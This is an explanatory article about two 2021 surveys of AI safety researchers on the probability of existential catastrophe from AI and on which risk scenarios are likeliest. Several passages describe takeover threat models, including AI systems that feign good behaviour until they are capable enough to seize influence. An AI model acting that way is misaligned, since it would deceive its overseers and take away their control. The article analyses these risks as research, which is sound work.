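# The 2021 surveys of AI safety researchers on existential risk

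## What did the two surveys ask, and whom?

In June 2021, two surveys on existential risk from artificial intelligence came out a week apart on the web forums where much of the AI safety field holds its debates. Existential risk here means the chance that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Rob Bensinger, 2021) asked people who work on the problem how likely such an outcome is. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett, 2021) mainly asked a partly overlapping group how it would happen.

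Earlier polls had gone to AI experts in general. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent questions to 550 people between 2012 and 2014, and Katja Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 a few years later. Scott Alexander, who recounts this history in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, notes that both polls may have missed people who think the subject is silly, since they may never respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 poll of AI researchers reports that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, but that figure doesn't cover people who never started. The earlier polls also asked about the overall chance of a very bad outcome, with little detail on how it might happen.

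The 2021 surveys went only to people working on AI safety or governance. These people have usually thought about existential risk from AI for longer than a typical machine learning researcher has. They are also more likely to believe the risk is large, since few people would choose this work otherwise.

### The terms

A credence is how likely a person thinks a claim is to be true, expressed as a probability. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if it killed no one. The risk level is the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, by any route.

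A risk scenario is one such route, described in enough detail that someone can judge how likely it is. Many researchers say "threat model" instead. *Solving the Right Problem*, a review project by Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute, is collecting these models. It defines a threat model by the causal mechanisms and pathways that lead from AI to the catastrophe.

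Bensinger asked about the overall level of risk, while Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's scenario question was about conditional probability, in this case the chance that an AI catastrophe takes a particular form, given that one happens. One person might set the risk level at 10% and think that a catastrophe, if it happens, has a 30% chance of being a war, which gives such a war a 3% chance overall. A colleague might set the risk level at 80% but agree about the 30%. The two would answer Bensinger's questions very differently but give the same answer to the scenario question.

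### Bensinger's two questions

Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. His survey of safety researchers grew out of an argument in which he criticised an analysis that gave a class of AI risk scenarios a low probability. In his criticism, he quoted a prediction he had made in 2017 about the safety researchers at five leading organisations. He had predicted that at least 80% of them would see a more than 10% chance that researchers will fail to solve some technical safety problem and that the future will permanently lose much of its value as a result.

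Bensinger sent the survey directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives shared it within OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. He asked the representatives to include everyone who researched long-term AI topics or had done a lot of such work. Between 3 and 26 May 2021, he got 44 replies from about 117 recipients (roughly 38%).

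The count of 117 recipients is a rough estimate. CHAI's representative gave a number from memory, and FHI's deliberately invited too many people. At OpenAI, the link went to an 85-person chat channel with a request that only people who fitted the description reply, so OpenAI's part of the total is a guess at how many did. Only 27 of the 44 respondents named an employer. Five of those worked at MIRI and none named DeepMind, so outsiders can't tell whether any DeepMind researchers took part.

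Question 1 asked for the probability that the future will be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical AI safety research. The survey defined this research as good technical work on how to get highly capable AI systems to produce reliably beneficial long-term outcomes. Question 2 asked for the probability of the same loss because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended. Respondents could enter any probability.

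Bensinger defined "not enough research" by comparison with a hypothetical world. In that world, engineers can run human minds as software, which lets ten thousand top researchers, well managed and well coordinated, spend 200 years of subjective time on technical AI safety. They do this well before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Everything else is the same as in our world. For Question 1, respondents estimated the chance that our future will be drastically worse than that world's. Bensinger explicitly ruled out a comparison with a world in which God hands over the perfect program.

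Someone who thinks that even this enormous effort might fail should therefore give a lower answer to Question 1 than to Question 2. Bensinger first planned to ask only Question 1, and added Question 2 because the researcher Carl Shulman suggested it.

Respondents read question 1 differently despite the benchmark. One answered 15%, assuming that the ten thousand researchers would give a blueprint to whoever builds AGI, who might ignore it. That answer would have been about 30% if the researchers built the system themselves. Another respondent thought that so much technical work might also fix coordination failures between countries, in which case a question about AI safety research would also cover nuclear war. Question 2 was also open to different readings, because the people who deploy an AI system may want something terrible. One respondent took it to be about AI that makes the future worse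 and answered 56%, but said the answer to the literal wording would be 38%.

One reader of the results wondered whether some of the very high answers came from people who thought the questions asked how bad things would be if too little research were done, or if AI defied its deployers. Another reader replied that they knew at least one person in the field with views that extreme, but didn't know whether that person had responded. This makes the high answers believable, but some respondents may still have misread the questions. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who had commented on the phrasing beforehand, advised readers of *Alignment Newsletter #152* to look at the exact questions, since the results could be quite sensitive to wording.

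The word "drastically" caused a longer dispute, because it could mean a large share of the future's value or a large absolute amount. On astronomical scales, even 0.1% is a colossal loss in absolute terms. Bensinger said that he meant a share, and that losing 10% of the galaxies humanity could otherwise reach would clearly be an existential catastrophe. Other readers objected that hardly anyone uses "existential catastrophe" so loosely. The philosopher Toby Ord reserves it for cases in which most of our potential is gone and very little remains, which sounds more like a loss of 90%.

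Bensinger reread Bostrom on existential risk, concluded that Bostrom's view was closer to Ord's, and said it was perhaps good that he had left his own threshold out of the survey. He still thought the threshold hardly matters if an AI catastrophe nearly always destroys 98% or more of the future's value, though he granted that giving a number would have been better. This defence works for respondents who had extinction in mind, but it works less well for one who complained that the phrase could describe either a ruined world or a wonderful one that might have been even better. That respondent answered 20% as a compromise between the two readings.

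### The scenario survey

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett ran their survey first, in August 2020, but published second. The field had started with one main picture of how AI could destroy humanity's future, which came from Bostrom and the MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Critics had since attacked it, and other writers had proposed alternatives, mostly in blog posts, but nobody had worked these out in much depth. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett thought it was no longer clear which scenarios the experts believed in, and therefore which ones deserved closer study.

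The survey went to 135 researchers, and 75 (56%) replied. It was aimed at people who had taken time to form their own views on existential risk from AI. Some were independent researchers, and the others worked at a range of organisations. Four of these organisations, MIRI, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy, were also on Bensinger's list. The others did not include OpenAI or DeepMind, but did include several groups with a strong interest in policy or in global risks generally, such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Of the 43 respondents who gave an affiliation, one worked at MIRI.

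The central question asked respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred and to give the probability that each of five scenarios was the one that happened, with "other scenarios" as a sixth option. The survey included these five because they were the most prominent in earlier discussion.

1. "Superintelligence". A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable enough to dominate the world, and the future then contains very little of what people value. The name comes from Bostrom's 2014 book. The authors later called it a probable mistake, because the book describes many scenarios and this is only the one that most people remember.
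2. Influence-seeking AI, which the survey labelled Part 2 of "What failure looks like", after a 2019 essay by the safety researcher Paul Christiano. Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and they behave well for as long as good behaviour keeps them running and in charge of important resources. Once they are capable enough they stop, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
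3. Easy-to-measure goals, Part 1 of Christiano's essay. AI systems pursue what people can measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a robot policeman with orders to cut the crime rate, which makes it as hard as possible to report a crime. Cases that also fit "Superintelligence" or influence-seeking AI do not count here.
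4. War. Humans fight other humans, and the result is a catastrophe that would not have happened without developments in AI. One country might press a sudden military advantage, for example, or a rival might strike first for fear that it will. The immediate cause is something people do deliberately, such as firing nuclear weapons.
5. Misuse. Somebody intentionally uses AI in a way that brings about the catastrophe, outside a war of the kind just described. Terrorists might design a new weapon with it, or a dictatorship might use it to crush dissent so thoroughly that the regime never ends.
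6. Other scenarios. Respondents could say in their own words what they had in mind. Samuel Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, later worked from all of these answers. They included crises that start in fragile automated infrastructure, a gradual erosion of values, institutions and human abilities, and bureaucracies that AI runs without human oversight.

Respondents were told not to give an estimate for any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. This rule keeps out pure guesses, but it may also bias the results. Clarke later made the general point that a strict entry test can skew the answers, because people who have thought longer about a scenario are likely to take it more seriously.

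Respondents also rated their confidence in their answers on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6, which stood for the certainty one has about a fair die. And the survey did ask about the risk level, from a list of preset percentages. It asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time, for the probability within 50 years, and for the probability if nobody aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationality put any more work or money into AI safety and governance. (These are the overlapping movements from which much of the field's staff and funding came.)

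Before the launch, about ten testers worked through the questions aloud on calls with the authors. More than once, the authors made a change that one tester wanted, and the next tester asked for the old version back. This happened with the question of whether the scenarios should be mutually exclusive, and the scenarios in the final version still overlapped somewhat.

The public account of the results is a shortened version, with the rest offered on request. Alexander had read the full paper and noted in 2021 that it was not public. It appears not to have been published since, and Martin, writing later, still links to the forum summary.

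Their definition of "due to AI" drew the sharpest criticism. A catastrophe counts as due to AI if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. The definition covers catastrophes that AI causes directly and those in which it is a necessary risk factor. It also covers a future in which people survive but use AI so poorly that they fall permanently and drastically short of what was possible.

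A reader noticed that the definition, taken literally, has a strange consequence, which is that it attributes some catastrophes to AI even though AI had no part in them. Suppose nobody has built AGI by 2050, and a nuclear war that year causes an existential catastrophe. If an AGI with the right goals would have prevented the war, the definition counts the catastrophe as due to AI.

In one reply, the authors said they had meant to include such cases and should have said so in the instructions. Schuett agreed that the criticism was justified. He guessed that the point had not occurred to most participants and probably did not distort the results much, but said this was hard to tell. At least one respondent, Daniel Filan, remembered being unsure whether to count those catastrophes.

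Another critic complained that the definition groups disasters caused by too much AI with those caused by too little, although the remedies are close to opposites. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett replied that different decisions about AI would have averted the disaster in both cases, and that they wanted to learn what people think goes wrong, not what to do about it. The critic's argument is stronger for the risk level, because someone who answered 10% could fear AI or fear doing without it. The problem is smaller for the scenario question, because all five named scenarios, including "war", require AI to play an actual part in the harm. A respondent who counted the war of 2050 could therefore only have put it under "other".

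## How likely did respondents think an AI catastrophe was, and why did the two surveys differ?

Bensinger asked respondents how likely it was that much of the future's value would be lost. The median answer (the middle one when all answers are ranked) was 20% for a loss caused by too little technical safety research (Question 1) and 30% for a loss caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted (Question 2). The means were higher, at about 30% and 40%, because very high answers raise a mean but barely move a median.

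Individual answers covered almost the whole range. One respondent gave 1.9% and 2%, and said this was not because they doubted humans would build AGI, which they thought 94% likely. Another gave 98% and 96%. A third gave ranges, 10–50% for Question 1 and 10–90% for Question 2. Many respondents warned that their figures were unstable or might change if they thought for longer.

Respondents who gave the same number could also mean different things by it. Several people answered 50% to Question 2, for example. One counted futures in which human preferences are so changeable that AI can only mould them into something arbitrary and then satisfy them. Another counted futures in which nobody ever builds AI advanced enough to bring about a near-ideal world, and said their answer would be more like 15% on a narrower reading of the question.

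Some respondents gave a much higher probability for Question 2 than for Question 1, which counts only the losses that a huge research effort would have prevented. One who answered 20% and 90% thought that enough technical research was necessary but far from sufficient, because so much else also has to go right. Another, who answered 26% and 66%, said that whoever builds the system might apply the solution badly or ignore it, that safe systems might always be less capable and lose out to competitors, or that the problem might have no solution. A very pessimistic person can therefore give a low answer to Question 1. A few people gave a slightly higher answer to Question 1 than to Question 2, including one at 73% and 70% who thought technical work could also prevent some AI disasters that have nothing to do with AI disobeying its deployers.

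In 2017, Bensinger wrongly predicted that at least 80% of researchers at five leading organisations would see a risk above 10%. Of the 19 technical or strategy researchers who named MIRI, FHI, CHAI or OpenAI as their employer, 11 (58%) answered Question 1 with a probability above 10%. Among the technical researchers alone, 10 of 15 did.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the shortfall. If 80% of such researchers held that view, a random sample of 19 would include 11 or fewer who held it only about 2% of the time. The exact threshold matters more, since at least two of the eight who fell short had answered exactly 10%. Bensinger thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but he also said he should have hedged more when he repeated the claim.

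Five of the six readers who forecast the median for Question 1 before seeing the results guessed too low, including Clarke, who guessed 5% for both questions.

### The gap between the surveys

Clarke had some reason to guess low, because his survey with Carlier and Schuett the year before had produced much lower estimates.

| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, Question 1: loss from too little technical safety research | 20% | about 30% |
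| Bensinger, Question 2: loss from AI not doing what its deployers wanted | 30% | about 40% |
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett: existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett: the same, within 50 years | 5% | 12% |

Individual answers to their question about the risk level ran from 0.1% to 100%, according to Astral Codex Ten. It summed up the result as a roughly 10% chance that unaligned AI (AI with goals its makers didn't intend) causes human extinction, which is too narrow because the 10% also covers war, misuse and catastrophes that kill nobody. The typical respondent's figure for extinction by unaligned AI was presumably lower.

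This breadth makes the gap between the surveys odd. Question 2 covers only one way for AI to ruin the future, while the other survey's question covers that way and several more. The broader question should get higher answers if the same people answer both consistently, but its median was a third of Question 2's.

The most obvious possible explanation for the difference is that Bensinger's survey had a larger share of respondents from MIRI, whose researchers are known for their pessimism. Five of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked were at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the other survey. Those five gave a mean answer of 80% to Question 2. Without them, the mean for all 44 answers drops from about 40% to about 35% ((44 × 40 − 5 × 80) / 39 ≈ 35). That closes about 5 of the 17 points between the two surveys' means.

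This may understate MIRI's effect, because 17 respondents named no employer and some of them may have worked there. Their mean for Question 2 was about 45%, compared with about 28% for the 22 people who named an employer other than MIRI. If the 17 were a mixture of MIRI staff averaging 80% and other people averaging 28%, five or six of them would have to be from MIRI. Leaving them out too would lower the overall mean to 28%, closing about 12 points of the 17-point gap.

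For that to be right, ten or eleven of the 17 people at MIRI who received the survey must have replied, a response rate of about 60%, compared with 38% overall. That could have happened, since the request came from a colleague. But people at MIRI made up 19% of the respondents who named an employer, only a little above their 15% share of the recipients.

Even the most generous version of this explanation leaves the medians far apart, at 26% for the 22 people at other named employers and 10% in the other survey. OpenAI's absence from the other survey doesn't help explain the gap either, because its staff averaged only about 21% in Bensinger's survey, which lowered his mean.

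The groups also differed in ways that are harder to measure. Bensinger guessed that the other survey had reached more people who had carefully forecast AI risk but mainly worked on something else, such as biosecurity. One reader suggested that people with less expertise defer more to what they see as the expert consensus, which might understate the risk if experts tone down their public statements.

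Clarke thought that "drastically less" valuable sounds more likely than "existential catastrophe", even though the two phrases meant roughly the same thing in the surveys. He also suspected that some of his own respondents had read "existential catastrophe" as extinction, despite the definition they were given. Both effects would contribute to the gap between the surveys' estimates.

AI Impacts' 2023 poll of AI researchers, a different group, gives some idea of how much wording can affect answers. Respondents were randomly assigned one of three similar questions about extinction, and the median answer to each was either 5% or 10%. Small changes in wording can apparently double a median, though people tend to give round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. Bensinger's survey and the one by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett differed more in their wording than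 those three versions did, but a threefold difference would still be a lot for wording alone to produce.

Bensinger acknowledged that respondents who knew where he worked and how high he thought the risk was might have leaned towards his view, or that the forum argument might have anchored them, pulling their answers towards a number they had just seen. Nobody can test either possibility with the data he published. However, the number in his widely visible prediction was 10%, which would have lowered most people's answers if it had anchored them. Pressure to agree with him is more plausible, but one reader who discussed the gap with him doubted that this effect could be so large.

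Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's respondents chose from a list of 33 percentages, while Bensinger's could type any number. Fourteen of the listed options were below 10%, only two were above 90%, and the middle one was 20%. Bensinger argued that such a list leads people to think low answers are normal. The low numbers also came first, and he had to scroll down three pages on his screen to reach 65%, though he doubted that the order mattered much.

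This is a good explanation for the low answers in the other survey, but it doesn't explain why Bensinger's were higher than nearly all other estimates of existential risk. A reader who keeps a database of such estimates ranked his results about fourth highest of roughly fifteen. Many of those estimates covered only the next century or a single type of catastrophe, which accounts for some of the difference.

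The two surveys' means differed by 17 points, which is probably more than chance alone would typically produce. If the answers in both surveys had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 30 points, which is probably on the high side, the means of two random samples of 44 and 75 people would typically differ by about 6 points.

MIRI's larger share of respondents explains somewhere between a third and two thirds of the difference in means between the surveys, and less of the difference in medians. The wording and the menu of options probably explain much of the rest, since both would shift the estimates in the observed direction. But nobody gave the two questionnaires to comparable groups of people, so how much each factor contributed is a guess.

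### AI researchers at large

The median estimates of AI safety specialists and other AI researchers differ surprisingly little, given that the specialists chose to work on safety. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, who had published in AI generally, gave medians of 5% or 10% for outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the version of the question. Across versions, 38% to 51% of them put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more. The specialists in the 2020 survey gave a median of 10% for a broader category of outcomes.

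About two thirds of these respondents thought good outcomes from human-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Some AI researchers object to such questions altogether. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam who took part in Grace's survey and regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey invited speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism. Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether AI researchers think existential risk is a concern. Van Erven's objection is a good reason to be cautious about the estimates, since respondents with no particular mechanism in mind may be reporting little more than a general feeling.

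A team at University College London avoided suggesting an answer by asking more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential threat was not the researchers' main concern. This doesn't contradict Grace's figures, because someone can think there's a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about something that is already happening.

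One explanation for low concern about AI risk is that many AI experts don't know the arguments, as Field (2025) suggests in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 responded. He asked how well they knew certain ideas and how far they agreed with statements about AI risk. Of the respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on.

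People who knew the idea better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. Its square is about 0.05, so familiarity is associated with only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Other comparisons look stronger. Among people who knew about scalable oversight, which means ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

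The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety. Field's experiment gives his explanation little support. Participants read a short passage, either a warning about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and their views hardly changed. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of what real familiarity would do, but one might expect a larger effect if missing information were the main problem. The most concerned participants were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning concepts, so gaps in knowledge were not limited to the less concerned.

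Unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain much of the spread among specialists, whatever it explains about AI researchers in general. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett chose respondents who had taken time to form their own views, and the answers still ranged from 0.1% to 100%. MIRI and OpenAI researchers know the same arguments, but their mean answers to Question 2 of Bensinger's survey were about 60 percentage points apart.

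Safety researchers' answers to Field's survey hint at what such researchers might disagree about. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 1.57 on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, a firm rejection, but 2.57 on whether future AIs will be mere tools without their own goals, which is not far from neutral. They seem to have agreed that the risk deserves attention but been much less sure about one of the main reasons for it. This evidence is thin, because their averages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered.

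### Did pessimists keep quiet in public?

Bensinger suspected that his results were higher than most published estimates because pessimists were less willing to state their estimates publicly. He argued that someone who calls a risk small but worth worrying about sounds like a careful scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a crank. A pessimist might also fear starting a panic, or not want to spend days answering critics.

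The keeper of the database objected that three earlier anonymous surveys, including the one by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, had also given lower figures than Bensinger's, and anonymity should have let pessimists give their real estimates there too. But anonymity may not make pessimists completely comfortable doing so. A respondent to the 2020 survey recalled feeling odd about giving 65% to things that reputable colleagues would probably put at 10%, even though the answers were, as far as they remembered, anonymous. They gave their real numbers anyway, but others may not have.

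In September 2026, many more people began to speak openly about the risk. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible in the press but admit their fear in private, which is close to what Bensinger had suspected. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had advised Bensinger on his survey questions in 2021. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, said that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

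Later that month, Neel Nanda of DeepMind said in a video that the chance of extinction was 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". The Jerusalem Post covered the video in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collected other public figures' estimates, some from before September.

| Person | Public estimate | Of what |
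|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | more than 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |
| Neel Nanda, DeepMind | at least 10% | human extinction |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | human extinction |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | a catastrophic outcome |
| Elon Musk | around 20% | "doom", undefined |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "doom", undefined |

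Apart from Yampolskiy's, these numbers are much closer together than the anonymous answers in the two earlier surveys. They are also lower than Bensinger's median for Question 2, and none is above the 25% median in a February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders. We would expect this if people with high estimates still hold back. But the table contains only six people, and most of their estimates cover something narrower than the surveys did. Hubinger's figure is high by the standards of those surveys, since it covers only the death of everyone within ten years, while the median respondent in the 2020 survey gave 5% to any existential catastrophe due to AI within fifty years.

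"More than 10%" and "at least 10%" are also lower limits, and someone who believes the probability is 60% could honestly say either. Ten per cent may be the number that people in the field are comfortable saying aloud. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that inside a lab the figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

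Incentives may also have changed direction since 2021. Critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that suits them. Several of the researchers deny this, and the charge fits Coxon poorly, since he attacked both companies when he left. Still, voicing alarm in public no longer makes a person look like a crank in the way Bensinger described. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% could easily share that preference, so the result doesn't show how likely the respondents thought a catastrophe was.

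Many who spoke up gave no number. In a post collected in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction but that humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the bad outcomes at the current pace. Paul Christiano, who had also advised Bensinger on his wording, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Any list of public estimates leaves out people who give no number, some of whom may be more pessimistic than those listed.

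## Which risk scenarios did they find most likely, and how far did they disagree?

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* found no clear favourite among the risk scenarios. The median conditional probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios". The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other".

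Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that this surprised him. He would have expected war and misuse to rank above more speculative scenarios like "Superintelligence", if only because people could do something terrible with AI before the more futuristic dangers arrive.

The scenarios had similar medians, but this doesn't mean that most respondents found them about equally likely. If three researchers each strongly favoured a different one of three scenarios, the three medians could still be equal.

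| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Second researcher | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Third researcher | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Mean | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The medians and means are perfectly even, although each researcher has a clear favourite. The medians also add up to only 30%, while each researcher's own answers add up to 100%. The real survey has a milder version of the same gap, since its six medians add up to somewhere between 70% and 82.5%. If all the respondents had divided 100% among the options in the same way, the medians would have added up to 100% too. (Respondents could skip scenarios they hadn't thought about, so the sum is only a rough guide.)

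### How wide was the spread?

Nearly all respondents (96%) gave a probability of 10% or less to at least one scenario, 89% did so for at least two, and 64% for at least three. A respondent could be in the 96% with a nearly even split across the six options, such as 10% for one and 18% for each of the other five.

Some researchers almost ruled out scenarios that others took seriously. Of the respondents, 77% gave at least one scenario a probability of 5% or less, and 51% gave at least two scenarios probabilities that low. The 77% can't all have dismissed the same scenario, because its median would then have been 5% or lower, and no median was below 10%.

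Every named scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. If each person's answers add up to 100%, nobody can have given 70% to two scenarios, so at least five people were each fairly sure of a different one. That could still be only five people out of 75, so the spread among the rest matters more.

The interquartile range is one measure of how far respondents disagreed. It is the distance between the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way up the ranked list, and it was between 15 and 31 percentage points, depending on the scenario. For "Superintelligence" it was 15 points, because a quarter of the respondents gave 5% or less and a quarter gave 20% or more. Even without the highest and lowest quarters of answers, estimates for this scenario differed by up to a factor of four.

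No option had a narrower interquartile range than "Superintelligence". Perhaps researchers' views had converged a little on the scenario they had argued about longest, but one number is weak evidence of that.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett also calculated the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the answers from their mean. It was 13 points for "Superintelligence" and between 9 and 18 points across all six options. To give a sense of scale, they compared this with an imaginary field split into six equal camps, each certain of a different option. The mean for every option would be 16.7%. One camp's answer of 100% would be 83.3 points above that mean, and the other five camps' answers of 0% would be 16.7 points below it, so the mean absolute deviation would be

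(83.3 + 5 × 16.7) / 6 ≈ 28 points.

This is the highest possible figure for an option with a mean of 16.7%, while perfect agreement would give zero. The 13 points for "Superintelligence" are a little under half the maximum. Six equal camps, each with a different favourite, would also produce 13 points if each gave about 56% to its favourite and about 9% to each of the other options. These camps would disagree a lot, but none would be very surprised if its favourite turned out to be wrong.

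Rohin Shah took the disagreement about scenarios as another reason not to put too much weight on Bensinger's results. The total risk is made up of the risks from particular scenarios, so disagreement about the scenarios makes estimates of the total seem less reliable. But an estimate of the total can be reliable even when the parts are uncertain. A doctor, for example, can be confident that a 100-year-old patient will die within fifteen years without knowing the cause.

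### Were there rival camps?

In the comments on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Bensinger asked whether respondents who found one scenario likely also tended to find certain others likely. Clarke replied that there were only weak correlations between some of the scenarios. He added that the correlations might have been stronger if the survey hadn't told people to skip scenarios they had thought about for less than an hour.

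The weak correlations are evidence against the field being split into two big blocs, one afraid of AI systems themselves and the other afraid of what people will do with them. If it were, respondents who gave a high probability to war would usually have given a high one to misuse too. But weak correlations are compatible with extreme disagreement. In the imaginary field of six camps, each certain of a different option, the correlation between any two options is only −0.2.

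Respondents leaned slightly towards the risks closest to their own work. Alexander reported that those in government and policy worried more about war and misuse, while technical respondents worried more about failing to solve hard technical problems. He found the graphs difficult to read, but estimated the difference at something like 10% versus 15%. This five-point gap is small compared with the interquartile ranges of 15 to 31 points, so most of the disagreement must have been among people in the same line of work.

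Respondents agreed more about the combined probability of the three misalignment scenarios, in which AI systems with the wrong goals take control ("Superintelligence", influence-seeking AI and easy-to-measure goals). The median answer was 50%, while the medians for the separate scenarios add up to no more than 37.5%. This suggests that many people who disagreed about how AI systems would take over still thought a takeover fairly likely.

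Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence" since their first year in AI safety or governance. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett noted that these respondents may have come to think another catastrophe would probably happen first, and warned against assuming that they had come to doubt the scenario's premises, such as a very sudden jump in AI capabilities. Most of the alternative scenarios had become prominent only in the four years or so before the results came out.

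Such a drop can also occur when a researcher's estimate of the total risk rises. Suppose she once put the total risk at 10% and gave "Superintelligence" half of it, or 5% overall. She later learns about several new dangers, raises the total to 20% and gives "Superintelligence" a quarter. Her conditional probability for the scenario has halved, but its overall probability is still 5%, so she is as worried about it as before.

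### Overlapping scenarios

These numbers can be taken at face value only if respondents sorted possible catastrophes into the six options in the same way. But the options weren't cleanly separated, and Clarke later suspected that even respondents who were happy with the categories had interpreted them somewhat differently.

Clarke and Samuel Martin later compared seven stories of AI takeover from the literature by how suddenly AI capabilities jump, whether one system takes over or many, and how the systems came to have the wrong goals. The survey's "Superintelligence" scenario is sudden and involves one system, while Christiano's two scenarios are gradual and involve many.

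Other combinations are possible. In a story by the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, many misaligned systems gradually spread through the economy, as in Christiano's scenarios, until one of them pulls ahead and defeats the others, as in "Superintelligence". In another, by the researcher Andrew Critch, several systems become superintelligent within months and divide the world between them. Two respondents could both have had Kokotajlo's story in mind but chosen different options, and the survey would have recorded this as disagreement.

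War can overlap with AI takeover too. In Clarke and Martin's account of influence-seeking AI, the systems may take over when humans are unusually vulnerable, for example during a conflict between states. A respondent who imagined a war that ends with AI systems in control could reasonably have chosen either option.

Clarke and Martin also read respondents' descriptions of their "other" scenarios and found that at least a few were explicitly variations on the three misalignment scenarios. They estimated that the seven takeover stories covered 50% to 75% of the probability respondents had assigned, and probably closer to 50%. The 50% figure for misalignment is therefore probably a little low, and some of the 20% median for "other" doesn't represent new dangers.

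A reader, Maxime Riché, argued in 2023 that the scenarios did not overlap that much overall, particularly the three misalignment scenarios with war and misuse. That seems right for most cases. If so, the 50% total for the three misalignment scenarios is more trustworthy than the separate figures for "Superintelligence" and influence-seeking AI, since moving a story from one misalignment scenario to another doesn't change the total.

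### What does an unconfident probability tell us?

Respondents had little confidence in their own answers, giving a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (certainty). Only the two ends of the scale had labels, so it's hard to say exactly what a 2 means.

A shaky 10% and a firm 10% justify the same bet today, but the shaky estimate is more likely to change with new information. A respondent who gave war 10% might move to 3% or 30% after a week of reading, whereas another week of thinking about a fair die wouldn't change anyone's one-in-six estimate for rolling a six. The survey therefore records what respondents thought in August 2020, and many of them might easily have changed their minds.

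Respondents' low confidence also makes their disagreement harder to interpret. If the same person would have given "Superintelligence" 5% one day and 20% another, some of the spread comes from wavering rather than stable differences between people. The survey can't separate the two because it asked each person only once.

The list of options may also influence unsure respondents. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, showed that people's probability estimates are biased towards an equal split across the events the questioner lists. They suspected that people start from equal probabilities and then adjust them too little.

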